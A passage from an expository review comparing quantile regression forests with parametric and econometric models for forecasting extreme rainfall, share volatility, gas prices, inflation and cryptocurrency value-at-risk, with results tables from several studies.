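With $w(z)=1$ above £200 and 0 below, this score penalises both missed spikes and false alarms. However, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* that the ranking of methods can depend on the weight function, and that such scores do not separate methods well when the events are rare.

### Forests with a fitted tail

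Taillardat and colleagues wanted forecasts of six-hour rainfall at 87 French weather stations that could exceed the local record. They first grow an ordinary QRF and then replace its forecast with a smooth distribution:

$$
F(y)=\pi+(1-\pi)\Bigl[1-\bigl(1+\xi y/\sigma\bigr)^{-1/\xi}\Bigr]^{\kappa},\qquad y\ge0 .
$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of no rain, which they take from the dry cases in the leaves. The expression in square brackets is the generalised Pareto CDF, and the power $\kappa$ adjusts the shape for light rain. They choose $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ so that three weighted averages of the distribution's quantiles match those of the forest. The hybrid adds the assumption that one formula describes everything from drizzle to cloudbursts. They report that the hybrid forests seemed to improve forecasts of heavy rain, and the French weather service, Météo-France, uses the method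 operationally.

Replacing the forest's distribution with a parametric one can make forecasts somewhat less accurate on ordinary days. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* tested two other parametric families on three-hour rainfall in France. The average CRPS was 1.0% higher than the plain QRF's with a truncated normal distribution and 0.3% higher with a shifted gamma distribution.

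The extremal random forests of Gnecco and colleagues use a parametric model only for the upper tail of the distribution. A forest first estimates a moderately high quantile for each case, usually the 80% quantile. For each training outcome above its estimated quantile, the method records the excess. To make a forecast, it fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses by maximum likelihood, weighted by the forest weights for the new case. The weights come from a generalised random forest, whose splits respond to changes in the quantiles and not only in the mean. The shape parameter is hard to estimate, so a penalty pulls it towards a common value for all cases, which can come from expert knowledge. The proof of consistency assumes that the excesses follow the generalised Pareto distribution exactly, with a heavy tail and parameters that vary smoothly with the covariates.

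In the main simulation, Gnecco and colleagues drew 2,000 training outcomes from a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its scale doubles when the first covariate is positive, and the other covariates have no effect. The true 0.9995 quantile is therefore 8.6 for half of the cases and 17.2 for the rest, and only about one training outcome exceeds the true quantile for its case. All methods did about equally well at the 0.8 level, but as the level rose to 0.9995, the QRF's errors became much larger than the extremal forest's. The extremal forest also did better with normal noise. The gap narrowed with very heavy tails, because the problem was hard for every method.

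Two parametric alternatives in the same simulation did less well. Additive curves for the Pareto parameters worked with very few covariates but deteriorated as irrelevant ones were added, so a suitable tail formula was not enough without a good way to find the covariate that mattered. The method of Taillardat and colleagues had large errors at extreme levels, probably because it fits the whole distribution and most of the data lie in the centre.

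Other researchers use block maxima in a similar way. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* fits a GEV distribution with forest weights, and *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) studies the theory of such weighted fits.

### Methods that continue a trend

A fitted tail does not help when a covariate leaves its training range, because the forest weights stop changing there. Local linear forests, which appeared in 2018, keep the weights but use them in a regression around the new case $x$:

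$$
\min_{a,b}\;\sum_i w_i(x)\bigl[Y_i-a-b^\top(X_i-x)\bigr]^2+\lambda\|b\|^2 .
$$

The forecast is $a$, the height of the fitted line at $x$. In the town example, weights spread over years 8 to 10 would give a slope of about 5 and a forecast near 175 for year 15, if the penalty $\lambda$ is small. If all the weight were on year 10, the slope could not be estimated. The method assumes that the relationship near the edge of the data continues in a straight line. It forecasts only a mean, so its results cannot be compared with a QRF's on the CRPS. The MOS forest in the Tyrolean rainfall study applies the same idea to a whole distribution, but that study did not test extrapolation.

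Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, make a less obvious assumption. Most regression models add noise to the outcome, $Y=g(X)+\eta$. Engression adds it to the covariate:

$$
Y=g(X+\eta).
$$

If the covariate stops at 10 in training and the noise $\eta$ lies between −2 and 2, the outcomes observed at $X=10$ come from $g$ evaluated at points between 8 and 12, so they contain information about $g$ beyond the training range. If $g$ always increases, the highest quantiles at 10 show what the median will be near 12. A method that estimates only the mean or the median would miss this. Engression therefore fits the whole distribution, using a neural network that turns random noise into outcomes and is trained on a loss equivalent to the CRPS. A wider spread of $\eta$ lets it extrapolate further. If the noise is instead added outside $g$, the method loses this advantage, but in a quadratic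 example that Shen and Meinshausen analyse, it extrapolates along a straight line.

They tested it on 590 tasks built from pairs of variables in real datasets. In each task, they trained on cases below some value of the covariate and tested on those above it, or the reverse, so every test case required extrapolation. They scored the squared error of the mean and counted how often each method did much worse than the best one:

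| Method | More than 30% above the lowest error | More than double the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Engression, tuned by cross-validation | 12% of tasks | 3% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| QRF | 62% | 28% |

The forest failed badly more often than even plain linear regression. In three further examples, the QRF's 95% intervals also covered far too few outcomes beyond the training range, while engression's coverage remained good. These tasks are harder for a forest than most real forecasts, where only some cases lie outside the range, but they suggest that when a forecaster expects covariate values beyond the training data, extrapolating the relationship with a simple assumption is usually safer than keeping the forecast constant.

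## Volatility, gas prices and inflation

Economic series contain little data for a flexible model to learn from. Rasp and Lerch trained their neural network for German temperatures on 1.6 million cases, but the euro area has only one inflation rate, published once a month. Successive values are also correlated, so each adds less information than an independent value would. If daily volatility has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically, 1,000 days give an estimate of the long-run average only as precise as one from about 53 independent days. Waiting for more data may not help, because the relationships can change in the meantime. Parametric time-series models deal with the shortage of data by fixing in advance the form of the relationship between past and future values.

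### Memory in a few numbers

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, the proportional changes in a price. Analysts can measure it for a single day by adding up the squared returns of every five-minute interval and taking the square root, which gives the realised volatility $V_t$. A turbulent day raises volatility for weeks afterwards. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi introduced in 2009, represents this with averages over the last day, week and month:

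$$
\hat V_{t+1}=c+\beta_d V_t+\beta_w\,\frac15\sum_{j=0}^{4}V_{t-j}+\beta_m\,\frac1{22}\sum_{j=0}^{21}V_{t-j}.
$$

Suppose the coefficients are $c=0.1$, $\beta_d=0.4$, $\beta_w=0.3$ and $\beta_m=0.2$. Today's volatility is 2%, and the averages are 1.4% for the week and 1.1% for the month. The forecast for tomorrow is $0.1+0.8+0.42+0.22=1.54\%$. Today's value has a total weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it has 0.07, and each of the other 17 days has 0.01. A regression with a separate coefficient for every day would need 23 coefficients instead of four.

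A forecaster can turn a volatility forecast into a forecast distribution for the return by assuming a family of distributions, such as the normal. If tomorrow's return is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1.54%, there is a 5% chance of losing more than 2.5%. Banks call this threshold, the 5% quantile of the return, the 5% value-at-risk.

GARCH models, which date from 1986, need only daily returns $r_t$. They update the variance recursively:

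$$
\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha r_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2 .
$$

Three parameters determine the influence of every past return on the forecast variance. With $\omega=0.1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.8$, and returns in per cent, the long-run standard deviation is 1%. A 5% fall on a day when the variance is at its long-run level raises the next day's variance to $0.1+2.5+0.8=3.4$, a standard deviation of 1.84%. The excess variance is then expected to shrink by 10% a day, halving in about a week.

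### Machine learning against HAR

Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, forecast the next day's realised volatility for 1,445 American stocks, using logarithms and a test period from January 2022 to November 2023. They fitted each model with and without the VIX, an index of the American stock market volatility implied by option prices. The table gives average losses, and lower is better. The QLIKE loss penalises underestimating volatility more than overestimating it.

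| Model | Squared error, without VIX | Squared error, with VIX | QLIKE, without VIX | QLIKE, with VIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, least squares | 0.425 | 0.419 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.432 | 0.425 | 0.314 | 0.313 |
| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.435 | 0.341 | 0.320 |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.350 | 0.344 |
| Boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.473 | 0.350 | 0.344 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.568 | 0.477 | 0.571 |

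HAR did best on both losses, even though the other models could use the last 100 daily values. But it also had newer data. Audrino and Chassot refitted HAR every day on the latest 630 trading days, while they trained the other models once, on data from 2016–2020, and tuned them on data from 2021. Retuning and refitting the forest daily would have taken about 1.7 hours per stock at the speed they report, or around 100 days of computing for all the stocks. Being quick to refit is a practical advantage for HAR, but because the other models weren't refitted, the scores don't isolate the benefit of its formula.

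They argue that earlier studies favoured machine learning because those studies refitted HAR too rarely, in one case only every 250 days. In their own data, HAR's errors rose substantially even when they refitted it every second day. Outdated coefficients are an unlikely explanation, since one more day among 630 can barely change them. Perhaps the forecasts between refits also started from older volatility figures, which would make them forecasts for more than one day ahead.

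Kilic (2025) compared the models on more equal terms in a Federal Reserve study, *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, refitting all of them once a year to forecast the volatility of the S&P 500 share index from 2006 to 2025. The table shows their squared errors when they used only past volatility and trained on either all earlier data or the latest ten years.

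| Model | 1 day ahead, all data | 1 day ahead, ten years | 22 days ahead, all data | 22 days ahead, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.261 | 0.275 |
| LSTM network | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.270 | 0.282 |
| Boosted trees | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 0.270 |

HAR remained competitive with annual refits, and Kilic found that quarterly refits did not change the rankings. The length of the training window mattered more for the boosted trees, whose one-day error was 16% higher with ten years of data than with the full history. HAR does not need the extra years because it has few coefficients. The result depends on the score, however. On QLIKE with the full history, all five machine-learning models were slightly better than HAR one day ahead (0.580 to 0.583, against 0.586) and slightly worse 22 days ahead.

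Two other econometric models performed best overall in Kilic's comparison. One day ahead, the best was a HAR model whose coefficients switch between two hidden states, with an error of 0.051. At 22 days it was ARFIMA, in which the influence of past shocks fades very slowly. These results need checking. ARFIMA's error was 0.104 at one, five and 22 days, although volatility should be harder to forecast a month ahead than a day ahead. The best models also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 abstract of *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, two other regime-switching models rank first. Machine learning did not rank first in either version.

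Branco, Rubesam and Zevallos (2024), in *Forecasting realized volatility*, similarly found no evidence that nonlinear machine learning generally outperforms linear models, using data on ten stock indices between 2000 and 2021. Adding predictors such as implied volatility and measures of sentiment improved daily and weekly forecasts.

The losses in both tables are for point forecasts of volatility, so they don't measure how well the models forecast the rest of the distribution. Kilic also forecast value-at-risk and expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds value-at-risk. The method divides each past return by the volatility forecast for its day, then multiplies all these ratios by the new forecast. With a volatility model such as HAR, the forecast distribution thus gets its spread from a formula and its shape from past returns, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose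 a distribution family. The rankings for these tail forecasts were less consistent, but machine learning again had no systematic advantage. Neither Kilic nor Audrino and Chassot tested a QRF.

### Natural gas prices

Berrisch and Ziel (2020), in *Distributional Modeling and Forecasting of Natural Gas Prices*, scored forecasts of the whole price distribution. They forecast the next trading day's price of two European gas contracts, Day-Ahead and Month-Ahead, which are named for when the gas is delivered (the following day or the following month). The data run from 2011 to March 2020, with more than 1,000 test days for each contract.

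Their models use a skewed Student's t distribution, because the Day-Ahead price, which averaged about €20, once fell by €20 from one trading day to the next. Its standard deviation follows a relative of the GARCH recursion:

$$
\tilde\sigma_t=\omega+\alpha|\varepsilon_{t-1}|+\beta\sigma_{t-1}+\gamma|\varepsilon_{t-1}|\,\mathbf 1\{\varepsilon_{t-1}<0\},
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the forecast error. Using absolute errors instead of squares limits the effect of a single spike, and the last term lets falls and rises in price have different effects. On Mondays, the Day-Ahead model multiplies the result by about 1.34, since a weekend's news has accumulated.

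The model also uses knowledge of the market to set the centre of the forecast. On the first trading day of a month, the Month-Ahead contract switches to a different delivery month, which makes its last price a poor guide, so the model uses the last price of the two-month contract instead. A forest given only past Month-Ahead prices could not make this substitution.

| Model | Day-Ahead CRPS | Month-Ahead CRPS |
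|---|---|---|
| Berrisch and Ziel's model | 0.283 | 0.213 |
| Vector autoregression with oil prices, t errors | 0.325 | 0.236 |
| Vector autoregression with oil prices, normal errors | 0.339 | 0.234 |
| Random forest, normal errors | 0.436 | 0.350 |
| Random forest, t errors | 0.452 | 0.360 |

The new model improved on the best benchmark by 13% for Day-Ahead and 9% for Month-Ahead. That benchmark was a vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts gas and oil prices jointly from their past values. An ordinary random forest, a more flexible learner, performed worst, with a CRPS more than 50% above that of the new model for both contracts. It was a weak benchmark, though, because it predicted only the mean, with 270 past prices as its only covariates, and Berrisch and Ziel fitted a single error distribution around its forecasts. A QRF with the same fuel prices and a measure of recent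 volatility would have been a much stronger benchmark.

Most of the gain over the linear benchmark seems to come from the spread and the tails. For Day-Ahead, the absolute error of the median fell by 7%, about half as much as the CRPS. Versions with a constant spread were among the worst that Berrisch and Ziel tried for either contract. Several of the economic covariates contributed almost nothing. Adding gas storage levels to the Day-Ahead model made its CRPS 0.05% worse, and neither final model includes them. Temperature is only in the Month-Ahead model, and Berrisch and Ziel find the sign of its coefficient implausible. They kept components that improved the out-of-sample CRPS, which makes the final models look a little better than they are, but a gap of 13% is too large to come from choices that changed the CRPS by a fraction of a per cent.

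### Euro-area inflation

The best case for a QRF in economics comes from a European Central Bank paper, *Density forecasts of inflation* (2023), published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025. In it, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes forecast headline inflation and core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Their forest had 500 trees with at least ten months in each leaf, and it used two lags of inflation and 60 economic variables, including wages, commodity prices and inflation expectations. They made forecasts once a quarter. The first used only about ten years of monthly data, up to December 2001, which was enough for at most 12 leaves per tree.

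The main benchmark averages 500 linear vector autoregressions, each with inflation and four variables drawn at random from the same dataset. A Bayesian prior shrinks their coefficients to limit overfitting.

| Months ahead | Headline, QRF | Headline, linear models | Core, QRF | Core, linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
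| 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

On the CRPS, the forest was clearly worse for headline inflation at nine months and slightly better for core inflation beyond three. Lenza and colleagues conclude that it should complement rather than replace the bank's linear models. That seems right, because the twelve-month forecasts cover only about 20 separate years and the models' ranking changed during that time. For headline inflation six months ahead, the linear models did better around the financial crisis of 2007–2009, while the forest adapted faster to the low inflation of the following decade. Both had difficulty with the surge after the pandemic, when headline inflation exceeded anything in the training data.

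The forest was also compared with the bank's survey of professional forecasters. For headline inflation in the current calendar year, its CRPS was 0.56 against the survey's 0.61 in the first quarter and 0.08 against 0.21 in the fourth. Part of this lead may come from revised data that the forecasters did not have at the time. Twelve months ahead, the survey was better, at 0.87 against the forest's 0.93.

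These scores are limited evidence about parametric models for two reasons. First, Lenza and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution to every forecast, including the forest's, before scoring. The comparison therefore tests how the centre, spread and skewness respond to the covariates, but does not measure the benefit of leaving the distribution's shape unrestricted. Second, the benchmark is a strong general-purpose linear method that draws its variables at random, rather than a model that an economist specified.

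### Value-at-risk for cryptocurrencies

Forests had their clearest success with cryptocurrencies, though only for one quantile. Görgen, Meirer and Schienle (2022), in *Predicting Value at Risk for Cryptocurrencies With Generalized Random Forests*, forecast the next day's 5% value-at-risk for 105 currencies. They used the generalised random forest of Athey and colleagues, which chooses splits to capture changes in the quantile. The covariates were the previous day's return and the standard deviation of returns over the last 3, 7, 30 and 60 days.

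The table shows how often this forest did better on the pinball loss and how often the difference was significant at the 10% level. A currency counts as a win if a statistical test predicted a lower loss for the forest on more than half of the days.

| Compared with | Currencies where the forest did better | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| QRF | 91% | 41% |
| 5% quantile of recent returns | 82% | 41% |
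| CAViaR, a GARCH-like recursion for the quantile itself | 75% | 24% |
| Linear quantile regression | 74% | 31% |
| GJR-GARCH, in which falls and rises affect volatility differently | 71% | 18% |

The QRF probably did poorly because its splitting rule compares only means, and the mean of a daily return hardly varies. The generalised forest was also honest, meaning that it used separate data to choose splits and to estimate quantiles, which may account for some of the difference.

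Görgen and colleagues also simulated returns from a GARCH model with normal errors and fitted each method to 500 days at a time. Returns fell below the forecast 5% quantile on 5.9% of days for the QRF and on 5.2% for both the generalised forest and the correctly specified GARCH model. A stricter test, which also checks whether these misses cluster, rejected the QRF in 94% of the simulations, the generalised forest in 50% and GARCH in 45%, so 500 days were too few for even the correct model to pass reliably. These tests measure calibration, and the study does not compare the pinball losses of the forest and the true model.

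On the real data, the forest did best for volatile cryptocurrencies with many small holders. GJR-GARCH and linear quantile regression matched or beat it for several stablecoins, whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar. GJR-GARCH also had a lower forecast loss than the forest around Bitcoin's crash of April 2013, when the price fell by almost half in a day. The forest's training data contained no fall that large. The forest handled later crashes better than GJR-GARCH did.

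### What the forecaster supplied

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the form of the past data given to each learner seems to matter. The gas-price forest received 270 separate past prices and forecast badly by comparison. Kilic's feedforward network received HAR's daily, weekly and monthly averages and matched HAR one day ahead. The successful cryptocurrency forest also received recent volatility summarised over several periods. Görgen and colleagues chose those periods using a simulation in which the forest's squared error was 0.124 with the 3-day standard deviation alone and 0.057 with all four standard deviations.

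Averages of this kind are domain-informed covariates that both parametric models and quantile regression forests can use. With them, a parametric model keeps an advantage if the response to them is nearly linear and stable over time, as it seems to be for share volatility. It also needs fewer years of data and can forecast a larger loss than any on record. A forest has the advantage when the response is irregular and the training window contains comparable episodes, as it did for the later cryptocurrency crashes.
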